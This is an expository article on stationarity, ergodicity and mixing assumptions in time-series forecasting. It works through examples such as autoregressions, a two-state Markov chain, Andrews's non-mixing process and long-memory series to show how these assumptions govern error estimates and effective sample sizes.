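# Stationarity and Mixing Assumptions in Time-Series Forecasting

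## What stationarity, ergodicity and mixing mean

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as daily electricity demand, monthly inflation or the hourly flow of a river. Forecasting means predicting later values from earlier ones. Methods range from repeating last week's values to large neural networks, but evaluators test them all in roughly the same way, by averaging their errors on dates whose outcomes are already known. Stationarity and mixing are two assumptions used to justify treating that average as an estimate of future error. Stationarity means, loosely, that the probabilities behind the series do not depend on the date. Mixing means that the dependence between values up to one date and values after a later date shrinks to zero as the gap between the dates grows.

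The evaluator needs such assumptions because there is only one series. A medical researcher can enrol more patients, but nobody can rerun the last ten years to see what electricity demand might have been instead. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (Shen and Wirjanto, 2015) points out that a statistician studying a time series typically has a single path and must draw every conclusion from it. The evaluator therefore has to use past errors to estimate future ones, and this can go wrong in two ways. The distribution of errors may be different next year. Or it may stay the same while the recorded errors depend on one another so strongly that five hundred of them provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent errors, and their average is still far from the true one.

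### The series and the process

A list of recorded numbers does not by itself define any probabilities, so statisticians treat the observed series as one draw from a stochastic process, a probability model for a whole sequence of observations. The process has a mean at each date, which is an average over all the sequences that might have occurred, but a single observed series can only be averaged over time.

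Stationarity is a property of the process that generates the data. English-language writers have often blurred this by using "time series" for both the data and the model, and the hydrologists Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, blame some of the later confusion on this habit. As an example, they plot 1,000 terms of a synthetic series and mark the first 150 as the past. These values jump upward at date 70 and drop by a smaller amount at date 120. Common practice would be to fit a separate model to each of the three stretches. Yet the process that generated the numbers is stationary, and shifts of level are part of its ordinary random variation.

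### Strict stationarity

According to Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, Andrei Kolmogorov used the word "stationary" in 1931 for a probability density that stays the same over time. The definition for a whole process came from another Soviet mathematician, Aleksandr Khinchin, whose name German journals spelled differently. Khintchine (1934), in *Korrelationstheorie der stationären stochastischen Prozesse*, required that for any number of dates t1, ..., tn and any shift u, the variables

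X_(t1), ..., X_(tn) and X_(t1+u), ..., X_(tn+u)

have the same joint distribution. This is now strict stationarity. The American mathematician Joseph Doob carried the idea into English the same year.

The condition covers joint distributions, so it constrains much more than the mean or the spread. The teaching notes *Stationarity* give an example using conditional distributions. The distribution of the third observation, given that the first equals c, must match the distribution of the eighth, given that the sixth equals c. Observations two steps apart are therefore related in the same way throughout the sequence.

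Suppose a forecaster applies a fixed rule to the last k observations. Its error at date t depends only on X_(t-k), ..., X_t, which have the same joint distribution at every date under strict stationarity. The error therefore has the same distribution in 2015 as in 2035, so an evaluator can treat past and future expected loss as equal. This argument requires the rule to stay fixed. A forecaster refitted every month on a growing record applies a slightly different rule each month, and its errors can shrink as the record lengthens even though the process is strictly stationary.

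### A dependent series can be stationary and mixing

Nothing in the definition asks for independence. The standard example is the first-order autoregression,

X_t = φ X_(t-1) + e_t,

where φ lies strictly between -1 and 1 and the e_t are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance σ². Draw the starting value X_0 from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/(1 - φ²). The variance of X_1 is then φ²σ²/(1 - φ²) + σ², which simplifies to σ²/(1 - φ²) again. The distribution reproduces itself at every step, and since the rule linking neighbours never changes either, all the joint distributions are the same after a shift. The process is strictly stationary. (The starting distribution matters. Begin at X_0 = 10 every time and the early observations sit near 10 while later ones do not, so that version only approaches stationarity.)

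With φ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.8, which is strong dependence. Observations h steps apart have correlation 0.8^h, which is about 0.11 at ten steps and 0.01 at twenty. If today's value is 4, well above the usual range, the best forecast is 3.2 for tomorrow but only 0.43 for ten days ahead. If today's value were -4, the ten-day forecast would be -0.43, with the same spread around it. Today's value therefore has almost no effect on the distribution ten days ahead, whose spread is already within one per cent of the long-run spread of the process.

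This fading is enough for mixing. The autoregression is a Markov chain, meaning that once the present value is known, earlier values do not help predict later ones. Bradley (2005) explains in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions* that for such chains, the dependence between the entire past and the entire future beyond a gap reduces to the dependence between the two observations at the edges of the gap. In this autoregression, that dependence goes to zero as the gap grows.

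Serial dependence, where observations at different times carry information about each other, violates independence but not stationarity or mixing. People usually think otherwise because the next value will probably be high after a run of high values, so the mean appears to move. The conditional mean, which is the expectation given the recent past, does move, but the unconditional mean of the autoregression is zero at every date. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari make the general point that once a forecaster has taken the observations into account, every statistical characteristic of the future can vary with time, even under a stationary model. Khintchine introduced stationary processes in order to study dependence, as the first class to consider among processes whose history matters for predicting their future.

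In work on machine-learning forecasters, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also lists temporal dependence and distribution shift as separate ways in which time series depart from the standard assumption of independent, identically distributed data.

### Weak stationarity

Strict stationarity is a claim about infinitely many joint distributions. Khintchine noticed that his own results used only means, variances and correlations, and that he could therefore put a less demanding condition in place of the full one without changing any proof. A process is weakly stationary if its mean is constant, its variance is finite, and the covariance of two observations depends only on the gap between them. (The finite, constant variance comes along as the covariance at gap zero.)

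Weak stationarity is enough for a linear forecaster judged by squared error. The best linear prediction rule for the next value and its mean squared error depend only on the mean and the covariances, so under weak stationarity both are the same at every date. This is not guaranteed for other forecasters or other losses. Covariances measure only linear dependence, and *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (2026), a survey of neural forecasters, warns that a series can have zero autocorrelation at every nonzero lag and still contain nonlinear dependence. For example, if each draw in a sequence of independent standard normal draws is multiplied by the draw before it, the products are uncorrelated, but a large product today makes a large one tomorrow more likely, with either sign. A neural network might learn to use such structure, but weak stationarity does not guarantee that the structure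 stays the same over time.

Despite their names, neither strict nor weak stationarity implies the other, and *Stationarity* has a counterexample for each direction. Independent draws from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance, are strictly stationary because every date has the same distribution. They are not weakly stationary, which would require a finite variance. The second example draws independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1 at odd dates and a Poisson distribution with mean 1 at even dates. The mean and variance are always 1 and all covariances are zero, so the process is weakly stationary. It is not strictly stationary, because the distribution changes between odd and even dates. An odd-dated value is never zero, while an even-dated one is zero with probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The chance of exceeding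 3 is about 5 per cent at odd dates and 2 per cent at even ones, which would matter to anyone forecasting how often values pass that threshold.

These are edge cases. A strictly stationary process with finite variance is always weakly stationary, and the two conditions coincide for Gaussian processes, in which every group of observations is jointly normal. The Cauchy example still matters for evaluating forecasts. The average squared error on such a series never settles, even though the distribution never changes, but the median absolute error would.

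### Exchangeability

Exchangeability is a much stronger symmetry than stationarity. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its observations in any way leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and every infinite exchangeable sequence is strictly stationary, because shifting a block of dates is a special case of reordering dates.

The autoregression is not exchangeable, because shuffling it removes the correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes*, a chapter written with economic data in mind, rejects exchangeability as too restrictive because the order of the observations matters in the models of interest, and it assumes stationarity instead. The distinction also matters for prediction intervals, because some popular methods for constructing them rely on exchangeability.

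### Ergodicity

Stationarity makes the expected loss constant over time, but estimating that loss from one series also requires ergodicity, the property that averages over one long series converge to the averages of the process. *Time Series I* (2012), a set of course materials, describes this as a series becoming representative of the whole process as it lengthens.

By the Birkhoff–Khinchin theorem, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics sets out in its entry *Stationary stochastic process*, the time average of any strictly stationary process with a finite mean converges with probability one, but the limit may be random. The process is ergodic when the time average converges to the mean, both for X_t and for every other quantity that has a finite mean and is computed from the process in the same way at each date. Because the definition covers these other quantities, an evaluator can apply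 it to losses.

If a number Z is drawn at random once and X_t = Z for all t, the process is strictly stationary, because shifting it in time leaves it unchanged. Each possible series is constant, so its time average is always Z, and more data will not move that average toward the mean of Z. A more realistic example is a batch of thermometers, each with its own fixed bias from the factory. Ten years of readings from one thermometer determine its bias but give almost no information about the average bias of the batch.

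The time average of a weakly stationary process converges to its mean (in the sense that the expected squared difference goes to zero) if and only if the average of the covariances over gaps 0, 1, ..., T-1 tends to zero as T grows. This criterion, which applies only to the mean, is met whenever the covariances themselves tend to zero as the gap grows, as they do in the autoregression. The random constant fails it because the covariance equals the variance of Z at every gap.

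*Learning from many trajectories* (2022) states that learning from a single trajectory is generally impossible without ergodicity. Non-ergodicity is less of a problem if the process is stationary. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) appeals to a decomposition theorem, under which every stationary process is a mixture of stationary ergodic ones and each realisation comes from just one of them. Someone who sees a single series can therefore treat the component that generated it as the whole process and lose nothing. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari likewise hold that a modeller who has accepted stationarity can always assume ergodicity too.

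That seems right if the forecaster keeps predicting the series that supplied the errors, but it is wrong if someone applies the result to another series. An error rate from one hospital or river is an average over one ergodic component, and another hospital or river may belong to a different one.

Ergodicity also doesn't guarantee any particular rate of convergence. The simplest case with a usable rate is again the weakly stationary one. The lecture *Inference II* shows that the variance of the average of n observations is approximately γ(0)τ/n, where γ(0) is the variance of one observation and τ is the sum of the correlations over all time gaps (positive, negative and zero). With independent data, τ equals 1. For the autoregression, τ = (1 + φ)/(1 - φ), which is 9 when φ = 0.8, so 900 observations estimate the mean about as precisely as 100 independent ones would, and the effective sample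 size is 100. But τ is infinite for some processes, and the formula covers only the average of the variable whose correlations were used to compute τ. A guarantee that holds for every loss and every forecasting rule at once requires a stronger condition.

### Mixing

*From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014) describes mixing as near-independence between the part of a sequence before some point and the part far enough after it. More exactly, if event A depends only on the past and event B depends only on the future beyond a gap of n steps, the probability that both occur must approach the product of their separate probabilities as n grows. This convergence must be uniform over all such events and all points in the sequence. Mixing coefficients measure the dependence that remains at each gap.

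If a process is mixing, an evaluator can cut a long record into blocks, ignore the stretches between them, and treat the blocks as nearly independent. Ergodicity alone does not guarantee this. *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting* (2012) assumes mixing as well as stationarity because otherwise a forecaster's average error on past data could approach its expected error arbitrarily slowly, and bounds for a record of finite length might not exist. The record contains less evidence than its length suggests because, as *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) explains, an observation adds less information the more predictable it is from the past.

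A strictly stationary process that mixes in this sense is ergodic, as Bradley notes. The converse fails, and a sine wave shows it. Let X_t = sin(t + U), where U is a phase drawn once, uniformly around the circle. Shifting the dates adds a constant to the phase, and a uniform phase plus a constant is still uniform, so the process is strictly stationary. It advances one radian per step. A full turn is 2π radians, an irrational number of steps, so the wave never returns to exactly the same point of its cycle and in the long run covers the whole cycle evenly. That makes it ergodic. (A wave with a period of exactly twelve steps would visit only twelve points, and which twelve would depend on U. It would be stationary without being ergodic.)

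Yet the wave does not mix. Its correlation at gap h is cos(h), which does not decay to zero as h grows. Any two neighbouring values determine all later ones through the identity X_(t+1) = 2cos(1) X_t - X_(t-1), so a forecaster who knows this identity can predict them without error. Lack of mixing therefore does not imply that a series is hard to predict, and it does not necessarily make averages converge more slowly. If a forecaster always predicts zero on this wave, the mean squared error after 100 dates is within 0.006 of its limit, one half, which is far closer than independent data would usually come. But an evaluator cannot apply theorems that assume mixing to this series.

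The autoregression can fail to mix for some kinds of noise. Neumann (2011), in *Absolute regularity and ergodicity of Poisson count processes*, recalls the case where e_t is +1 or -1 with equal probability and φ is nonzero and at most 1/2 in size. The term φX_(t-1) is then never larger than 1 in size, so the sign of X_t reveals e_t, and subtracting e_t and dividing by φ gives X_(t-1). With φ = 1/2, a value of 1.3 today implies 0.6 yesterday, -0.8 the day before and 0.4 the day before that. Today's value therefore determines the entire past, which rules out all the usual forms of mixing. The process is still stationary and ergodic, and its correlations still fade at the rate φ^h. With normal noise, X_t no longer determines X_(t-1), and the process mixes.

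A process can be mixing without being stationary. Bradley defines mixing for sequences that need not be stationary, using the strongest dependence across a given gap over all dates. Let X_t = 0.1t + e_t, with independent noise of variance 1. The observations are independent, so the process mixes trivially, but its mean rises. A forecaster who predicts 5.05 at every date, the mean level over the first hundred, has an expected squared error of about 9 across those dates and about 225 at date 200. The early errors are plentiful and independent, but they are a poor guide to later errors because the distribution has changed.

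The random walk is the autoregression with φ = 1, so each value equals the previous one plus new noise e_t. Starting from zero, its variance after t steps is tσ², which grows without limit, so it is not stationary in either sense. It does not mix either. The correlation between its values at dates s and s + n is √(s/(s + n)), which is still 0.995 for a gap of 100 steps starting at date 10,000. A forecaster who predicts the walk's long-run average makes errors that grow with time, while one who predicts "no change" makes errors e_t, which are independent with a constant distribution. The losses that evaluators average can therefore be stationary even when the series is not.

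The table collects the examples. Ergodicity has a meaning here only for stationary processes.

| Process | Independent over time | Strictly stationary | Weakly stationary | Ergodic | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, φ between -1 and 1 and not 0, normal noise, stationary start | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same with ±1 noise and φ nonzero, at most 1/2 in size | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
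| Independent Cauchy draws | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Alternating exponential and Poisson draws | yes | no | yes | for the mean | yes |
| One random constant (finite variance), repeated | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sine wave, random phase, irrational frequency | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Independent draws with a rising mean | yes | no | no | not defined | yes |
| Random walk | no | no | no | not defined | no |

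## How mixing is measured and which models satisfy it

Half of the processes in the table above mix. With a record of a few hundred observations, knowing whether a process mixes is little help, because an evaluator needs to know how much dependence remains across a gap of ten or fifty steps. Mixing coefficients measure that dependence for each gap n.

### Four coefficients

Fix a date j. Let A be any event that depends only on observations up to j, and let B be any event that depends only on observations from j + n onwards. The four most common coefficients compare such events in different ways:

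- alpha(n) is the largest possible difference between the probability that A and B both occur and the product of their separate probabilities.
- beta(n) adds up such differences over a whole list of past and future events. It equals the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the true joint distribution of past and future and one in which the two are independent.
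- phi(n) is the most that learning of a past event can change the probability of a future one.
- rho(n) is the largest correlation between any quantity computed from the past and any quantity computed from the future.

In formulas:

alpha(n) = sup |P(A and B) - P(A)P(B)|

beta(n) = sup ½ Σ_i Σ_k |P(A_i and B_k) - P(A_i)P(B_k)|

phi(n) = sup |P(B given A) - P(B)|, over events A with P(A) > 0

rho(n) = sup |Corr(f, g)|

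Here "sup" is the least upper bound over all choices of events and all dates j. In beta(n), the A_i are finitely many past events of which exactly one must occur, and the B_k are future events of the same kind. In rho(n), f and g have finite variance. The coefficient phi(n) is unrelated to the φ of the autoregression.

The formulas take the largest value over all dates j, so they also apply to sequences that are not stationary. Under strict stationarity, every date gives the same value.

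A process is alpha-mixing if alpha(n) tends to zero, and the other mixing conditions are defined the same way from their own coefficients. The previous section called alpha-mixing simply "mixing". Murray Rosenblatt introduced it in 1956. In *Short Range and Long Range Dependence*, he recalls that he wanted a central limit theorem for dependent observations and arrived at the condition through an argument of Sergei Bernstein's that cuts a sequence into blocks. Eberhard Hopf and others had already studied weaker kinds of mixing in ergodic theory, but the field began to grow rapidly with Rosenblatt's paper, according to Bradley's *Murray Rosenblatt's Contributions to Strong Mixing*. Volkonskii and Rozanov published beta-mixing in 1959 and credited it to Kolmogorov. Ibragimov introduced phi-mixing the same year, and Kolmogorov and Rozanov introduced rho-mixing in 1960.

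The names can mislead. Alpha-mixing also goes by "strong mixing", although it is the weakest of the four, and beta-mixing by "absolute regularity".

### A chain with two states

A symmetric two-state Markov chain is simple enough that we can calculate every mixing coefficient by hand. Suppose a machine is either running or stopped, and each day it switches state with probability 0.1. It starts in each state with probability one half, which makes the chain strictly stationary. Let λ = 1 - 2(0.1) = 0.8. After n days, the machine is in its original state with probability (1 + λ^n)/2.

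Because this is a Markov chain, only the two observations at the edges of the gap matter, which leaves four joint outcomes. "Running now and running n days later" has probability (1 + λ^n)/4, compared with 1/4 under independence. The other three outcomes also differ from 1/4 by λ^n/4, so alpha(n) = λ^n/4. Half the sum of the four differences gives beta(n) = λ^n/2. Knowing today's state raises the probability of the same state n days later from 1/2 to (1 + λ^n)/2, so phi(n) is also λ^n/2. Any function of a two-valued variable is a linear function of it, so rho(n) is the ordinary correlation, λ^n.

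| Gap n | alpha(n) | beta(n) | phi(n) | rho(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The beta column gives an upper limit on how much the probability of any event involving the past and the future could change if the future were replaced with an independent copy. The limit is 0.054 when that future starts ten days ahead and 0.006 when it starts twenty days ahead.

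If the machine always starts in the running state, the chain is no longer stationary, but alpha(n) is still λ^n/4. The dependence at date j is p(1 - p)λ^n, where p is the probability that the machine is running at j, and it approaches λ^n/4 as p approaches one half over time.

If a machine switches every day with certainty, however, one observation determines all later ones, and beta(n) stays at 1/2 for every gap. Bradley reports a theorem by Henry Berbee that for any strictly stationary ergodic process, beta(n) tends to 1 - 1/p, where p is a whole number or infinity. The process is beta-mixing if p = 1, and a larger finite p is a period. For example, if demand follows a weekly pattern plus independent noise, and the starting weekday is drawn at random, past observations reveal the weekday, so beta(n) never falls below 6/7. Berbee also proved that once the phase is known, successive blocks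 of p observations do mix. An evaluator who knows which day is Monday can therefore treat each whole week as one observation from a mixing process.

### How the four conditions are related

Bradley's survey collects the inequalities that order the coefficients:

2 alpha(n) ≤ beta(n) ≤ phi(n)

4 alpha(n) ≤ rho(n) ≤ 2√phi(n)

Phi-mixing therefore implies both beta-mixing and rho-mixing, and each of those implies alpha-mixing. No other implications hold among the four. In the two-state chain, 2 alpha(n), beta(n) and phi(n) are equal, but in general they can differ greatly.

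Phi-mixing is too strong an assumption for much time-series work. A stationary Gaussian process has phi(n) equal to 0 or 1 at each gap, and it is phi-mixing only if observations more than some fixed number of steps apart are exactly independent. The Gaussian autoregression with φ = 0.8 is therefore not phi-mixing. Its correlation at twenty steps is only 0.012, but phi(n) is computed by conditioning on any past event of positive probability, however small. If today's value were 1,000, the expected value in twenty steps would be about 11.5, far outside the usual range. Beta(n) averages over possible pasts, so such an event contributes almost nothing to it. For this autoregression, rho(n) is 0.8^n, so alpha(10) is at most 0.027.

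Infinitely many independent copies of the two-state chain, with their states encoded as the digits of one number, form a process that is rho-mixing but not beta-mixing. Bradley cites a theorem of Csáki and Fischer showing that the combined process has the largest rho(n) of its parts, which is still 0.8^n. By the law of large numbers, 55.4 per cent of the digits agree between two dates ten steps apart, whereas 50 per cent would agree if the two dates were independent. The event that 55.4 per cent agree therefore has probability 1 for the process and 0 under independence, which makes beta(10) equal to 1. The same argument gives beta(n) = 1 at every gap. The effect is weaker with finitely many copies but still matters. For 100 independent chains, Bradley's general upper bound on beta(10) is 0.996, compared with 0.054 for one chain.

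For similar reasons, Han and Wu (2019), in *Probability inequalities for high dimensional time series under a triangular array framework*, warn against applying textbook mixing results to models whose dimension grows with the sample size.

Mixing alone also does not imply any particular rate of decay. Kesten and O'Brien showed in 1976 that all these coefficients can fall to zero arbitrarily slowly, so a theorem about a finite record requires a rate as well as mixing.

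### Central limit theorems and standard errors

With a rate, an evaluator can attach a standard error to an average. The usual tool is a central limit theorem, which makes the average of n observations approximately normal around the true mean when n is large. Bradley, in *Strong Mixing Conditions*, gives a version that Ibragimov proved in 1962 for strictly stationary sequences. It requires, for some δ > 0,

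E|X_t|^(2+δ) < ∞ and Σ alpha(n)^(δ/(2+δ)) < ∞.

A series with fewer finite moments must mix faster. Suppose alpha(n) falls like n^(-a). The sum is finite when a > 1 + 2/δ, so a series with finite fourth moments (δ = 2) needs a > 2, while one with only finite third moments (δ = 1) needs a > 3. If alpha(n) falls exponentially, any δ > 0 is enough. Bradley and Herrndorf each found counterexamples in 1983 showing that with only a finite variance (δ = 0), no mixing rate is fast enough, short of exact independence beyond some gap.

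The theorem also applies to losses. If the loss at date t depends only on X_(t-k), ..., X_t, then two losses n steps apart depend on stretches of the series that are n - k steps apart. The losses' alpha(n) is therefore at most the series' alpha(n - k). The moment condition is harder to meet for squared errors, because a squared error has a finite moment of order 2 + δ only if the error has one of order 4 + 2δ.

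The standard error comes from the covariances. Write γ(k) for the covariance at gap k. Among n observations there are n - k pairs at gap k, so

Var(average) = (1/n) [γ(0) + 2 Σ (1 - k/n) γ(k)], summing over k = 1, ..., n - 1.

As n grows, the bracket tends to the long-run variance, γ(0) + 2 Σ γ(k) over all positive k. This is the variance of one observation plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later ones. *A new test of multivariate nonlinear causality* includes it in a statement of Ibragimov's theorem, where the two conditions above guarantee that it is finite. It must also be positive. It is zero, for example, if X_t = e_t - e_(t-1) with independent noise e_t, because the sum of n observations is then e_n - e_0, whose variance does not grow with n.

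For an autoregression γ(k) = γ(0)φ^k, and the geometric series sums to φ/(1 - φ). The long-run variance is therefore

γ(0) [1 + 2φ/(1 - φ)] = γ(0)(1 + φ)/(1 - φ).

The mean of m independent observations would have variance γ(0)/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective sample size for the mean, m = n(1 - φ)/(1 + φ). At φ = 0.8, 900 observations have an effective sample size of 100, the figure given in the previous section. (Keeping the factors 1 - k/n changes it to 100.5.) If an evaluator treats the 900 observations as independent, the standard error is a third of its correct size, and a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true mean only about 49 per cent of the time.

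Effective sample size depends on the quantity being averaged, so one series can have several. If a forecaster always predicts zero on the same Gaussian autoregression, with φ = 0.8, the squared errors are X_t², whose correlation at gap k is φ^(2k). The effective sample size of 900 squared errors is then 900 divided by (1 + φ²)/(1 - φ²), or 4.56, which gives about 198. The best one-step forecaster makes independent errors e_t, so its 900 squared errors have an effective sample size of 900. With φ = -0.8, high and low values alternate and partly cancel, so 900 observations estimate the mean as precisely as 8,100 independent ones.

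### Models that mix

Every stationary finite-state Markov chain that can reach all its states and has no fixed period mixes exponentially fast in all four senses. For chains on the real line, Bradley's survey states that beta(n) falls exponentially if and only if the chain is geometrically ergodic, meaning that the distribution of X_n approaches the stationary one exponentially fast from almost every starting value.

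The standard linear models are ARMA (autoregressive moving-average) models, in which each value is a linear combination of a few past values and a few past noise terms, plus new noise. *A Note on Strong Mixing* (Bandyopadhyay, 2006) reviews the theorems on mixing in these models. Pham and Tran proved in 1985 that a stationary ARMA process is beta-mixing at an exponential rate if the noise has a sufficiently smooth density, as normal noise does, and a finite moment of some positive order. Athreya and Pantula showed in 1986, under weaker conditions on the noise, that a stable autoregression is alpha-mixing from any starting distribution. Their result requires that part of the noise distribution have a density and that the noise not be extraordinarily heavy-tailed, but it gives no mixing rate.

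ARMA processes are special cases of linear processes, X_t = Σ w_j e_(t-j), which can have infinitely many weights w_j. Slowly decaying weights slow the mixing. If the noise has finite variance and the weights fall like j^(-7), Pham and Tran's general bound on beta(n) falls like n^(-3), provided their other conditions hold. At that rate, Ibragimov's theorem requires a finite moment of some order above three. Mixing proofs have been error-prone even for linear models. Chanda published a general theorem in 1974, and in 1977 Gorodetskii found a counterexample and added conditions.

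GARCH models describe financial returns whose volatility varies. In the simplest version the return is r_t = s_t z_t, with independent standard normal z_t, and the variance follows

s²_(t+1) = ω + (a z_t² + b) s²_t,

where ω, a and b are positive. The variance is a Markov chain, and its expected next value is ω + (a + b)s²_t. If a + b is less than 1, a high variance tends to fall back, and since normal noise can carry the chain into any part of its range, it is geometrically ergodic. The returns are then beta-mixing at an exponential rate.

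Fast mixing does not guarantee a usable standard error. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.84, each step multiplies the expected square of the variance by at least E[(a z_t² + b)²] = 3a² + 2ab + b², which is about 1.025. Because this exceeds 1, the stationary fourth moment of the returns is infinite. If the forecast is always zero, the squared errors mix exponentially fast but have infinite variance, so Ibragimov's theorem does not apply to their average.

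### An autoregression that does not mix

The smoothness condition on the noise is needed. In 1984 Donald Andrews gave a direct proof that some first-order autoregressions are not alpha-mixing, where earlier proofs by Ibragimov and Linnik and by Chernick had argued by contradiction. His theorem covers coefficients up to 1/2 and noise that takes two values. The clearest case is

X_t = X_(t-1)/2 + e_t,

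where e_t is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. (Up to shifting and rescaling, this is the φ = 1/2 case of the ±1 autoregression in the previous section.) The stationary distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and correlations halve at each step, reaching about 0.001 at a gap of ten.

In binary, halving X_(t-1) moves its digits one place to the right, and e_t fills the first place with a new random digit to give X_t. If yesterday's value was 0.0110... and the new digit is 1, today's value is 0.10110.... Deleting the first n digits of today's value therefore recovers X_(t-n) exactly.

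Let A be the event that X_0 is below 1/2, which means that its first digit is 0. Let B be the event that digit n + 1 of X_n is 0. These are the same event, with probability 1/2, so P(A and B) - P(A)P(B) = 1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4. Since alpha(n) cannot exceed 1/4, it equals 1/4 at every gap n.

Averages of this series are still reliable. The long-run variance is three times the variance of one observation, so the average of 300 observations is about as precise as the average of 100 independent ones, and it is approximately normal. The dependence that prevents mixing is in digits that no ordinary forecaster uses. If an instrument keeps only the first ten binary digits, roughly three decimal places, each recorded value depends on only the last ten noise terms. Recorded values ten or more steps apart are therefore exactly independent, and the recorded series mixes in all four senses. Changing the noise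 slightly also restores mixing. If e_t is a normal draw one time in a hundred and a coin toss otherwise, Athreya and Pantula's theorem applies.

### Long memory

Long memory is a more serious failure for an evaluator because the covariances fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, and so is the long-run variance. The standard example is a linear process whose weights fall like j^(-b), with b between 1/2 and 1. Its covariances at gap k fall like k^(1-2b). With b = 0.6 this is k^(-0.2), so increasing the gap from 10 to 10,000 reduces the covariance by only a factor of about four.

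Such a process is strictly stationary and ergodic, and its averages converge, but very slowly. The variance of a sum of n observations grows like n^(3-2b) instead of n, and Han and Wu quote a bound on large deviations of the sum that contains the same power of n. At b = 0.6, the standard error of the average falls like n^(-0.1), so halving it takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a short-memory series. The ratio of effective to actual sample size shrinks towards zero as the record lengthens.

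A Gaussian process of this kind is not alpha-mixing either. The variance of a long sum grows like n^1.8, so doubling the length multiplies the variance by 2^1.8, or 3.48. If the two halves were uncorrelated, the variance would only double, so their correlation must be 0.74. Leaving out a fixed gap between the halves doesn't change this correlation once they are long enough, so rho(n) is at least 0.74 at every gap. Kolmogorov and Rozanov proved that rho(n) is at most 2π alpha(n) for Gaussian processes, so alpha(n) never falls below about 0.12.

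### Alternatives to mixing

Andrews's process shows that mixing excludes some series whose averages still follow the usual limit theorems. Probabilists have responded with conditions that ignore the kind of dependence found in a value's low-order digits.

Near-epoch dependence allows X_t to depend on the infinite past of an underlying mixing sequence, provided that a recent stretch of that sequence can approximate X_t with an error that goes to zero as the stretch lengthens. In Andrews's process, the underlying sequence is the independent noise. The latest ten noise terms approximate X_t with a root-mean-square error below 0.0003, and each further term halves the error. Jensen uses the same idea in *Central limit theorem for functions of weakly dependent variables* to prove a central limit theorem for sums of variables that weakly dependent ones can approximate.

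Alpha-mixing compares the past with the future and covers every event, including "digit 11 is 0". The weak dependence condition of Doukhan and Louhichi (1999) makes the same comparison using only bounded Lipschitz functions, for which a small change in the input produces at most a proportionally small change in the output. Han and Wu state the condition as a limit on the covariance between one such function of the past and another of the future. The limit is the product of two factors, one that shrinks as the gap grows and one that depends on how steep the functions are and how many observations they use. In Andrews's process, replacing X_0 by an independent copy changes X_n by at most 2^(-n). A function with slope at most L therefore changes by at most L/2^n, and the covariance is also at most L/2^n. A function that reads digit 11 would need a slope of about a thousand or more.

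Wei Biao Wu's physical dependence measure (2005) starts from the mechanism that generates the series. Wu treats a random process as a physical system and measures how far its outputs depend on its inputs. Suppose X_t = g(..., e_(t-1), e_t) for independent noise. Replace the single term e_0 by an independent copy, leave the rest alone, and call the new value at date h X'_h. The measure is

δ_p(h) = (E|X_h - X'_h|^p)^(1/p).

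For Andrews's process, δ_2(h) is about 0.35/2^h. Han and Wu point out that anyone who knows g can compute δ_p(h) by simulation, which is rarely feasible for mixing coefficients. Limit theorems usually require the sum of δ_p(h) over all h to be finite. Andrews's process meets this condition, but long-memory processes do not, because their δ_p(h) falls too slowly, like h^(-b), for the sum to converge. Stationarity is optional here too, and *Max-laws of large numbers for weakly dependent high dimensional arrays with applications* (2025) lets g change from date to date.

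Neither physical dependence nor mixing implies the other. Heinrichs (2026), in *A Note on Physical Dependence and Mixing Conditions for Triangular Arrays*, gives an example that is mixing but has no physical dependence measure, the reverse of Andrews's example. Independent draws from a Pareto distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean are mixing because they are independent, but the physical measure is undefined for them because it requires at least a finite mean. Heinrichs also proves that if the relevant densities are smooth enough, beta(k) is at most a constant times the square root of the sum of δ_1(h) from h = k onwards. The square root makes the bound loose. For the Gaussian autoregression with φ = 0.8, the bound falls to about 11% of its value every twenty steps, while the correlation falls to 1.2%.

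The weaker conditions are harder to apply when evaluating a forecaster. Any loss computed from a fixed window of a mixing series is itself mixing, however irregular the forecasting rule. Doukhan and Louhichi's condition carries over directly only when the loss is a Lipschitz function of the data. This rules out the loss of a decision tree, whose forecast jumps when an input crosses a threshold, and a score that counts how often an outcome exceeds a limit. In those cases, an evaluator must also show that observations rarely fall close to the threshold. Assuming mixing avoids this step, but the mixing rate has to come from a model of the series, since no finite record can confirm one.

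## Why real series are rarely strictly stationary

Strict stationarity requires every joint distribution to stay the same when all its dates shift equally, so a change in variance alone violates it. A change in the dependence between values at different dates also violates it, even if the distribution of each single value stays the same.

Suppose a Gaussian autoregression has mean 0 and variance 1 throughout. The correlation between neighbouring values is 0.8 up to some date and 0.5 afterwards, while the noise variance rises from 0.36 to 0.75, which keeps the total variance at 1. Histograms of the values before and after the change look alike. But a forecaster who always predicts 0.8 times the latest value has an expected squared error of 0.36 before the change and 0.84 after it.

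### What makes distributions change

Growth is the most visible cause. Hendry and Pretis report in *All Change!* that UK nominal wages rose by more than 70,000 per cent between 1860 and 2014, and that real wages rose sevenfold. Wages at the start and end of that period could not plausibly have come from the same distribution. Switching to growth rates helps only partly, because these change too. Real wages grew by an average of 0.7 per cent a year before 1945 and 1.8 per cent afterwards.

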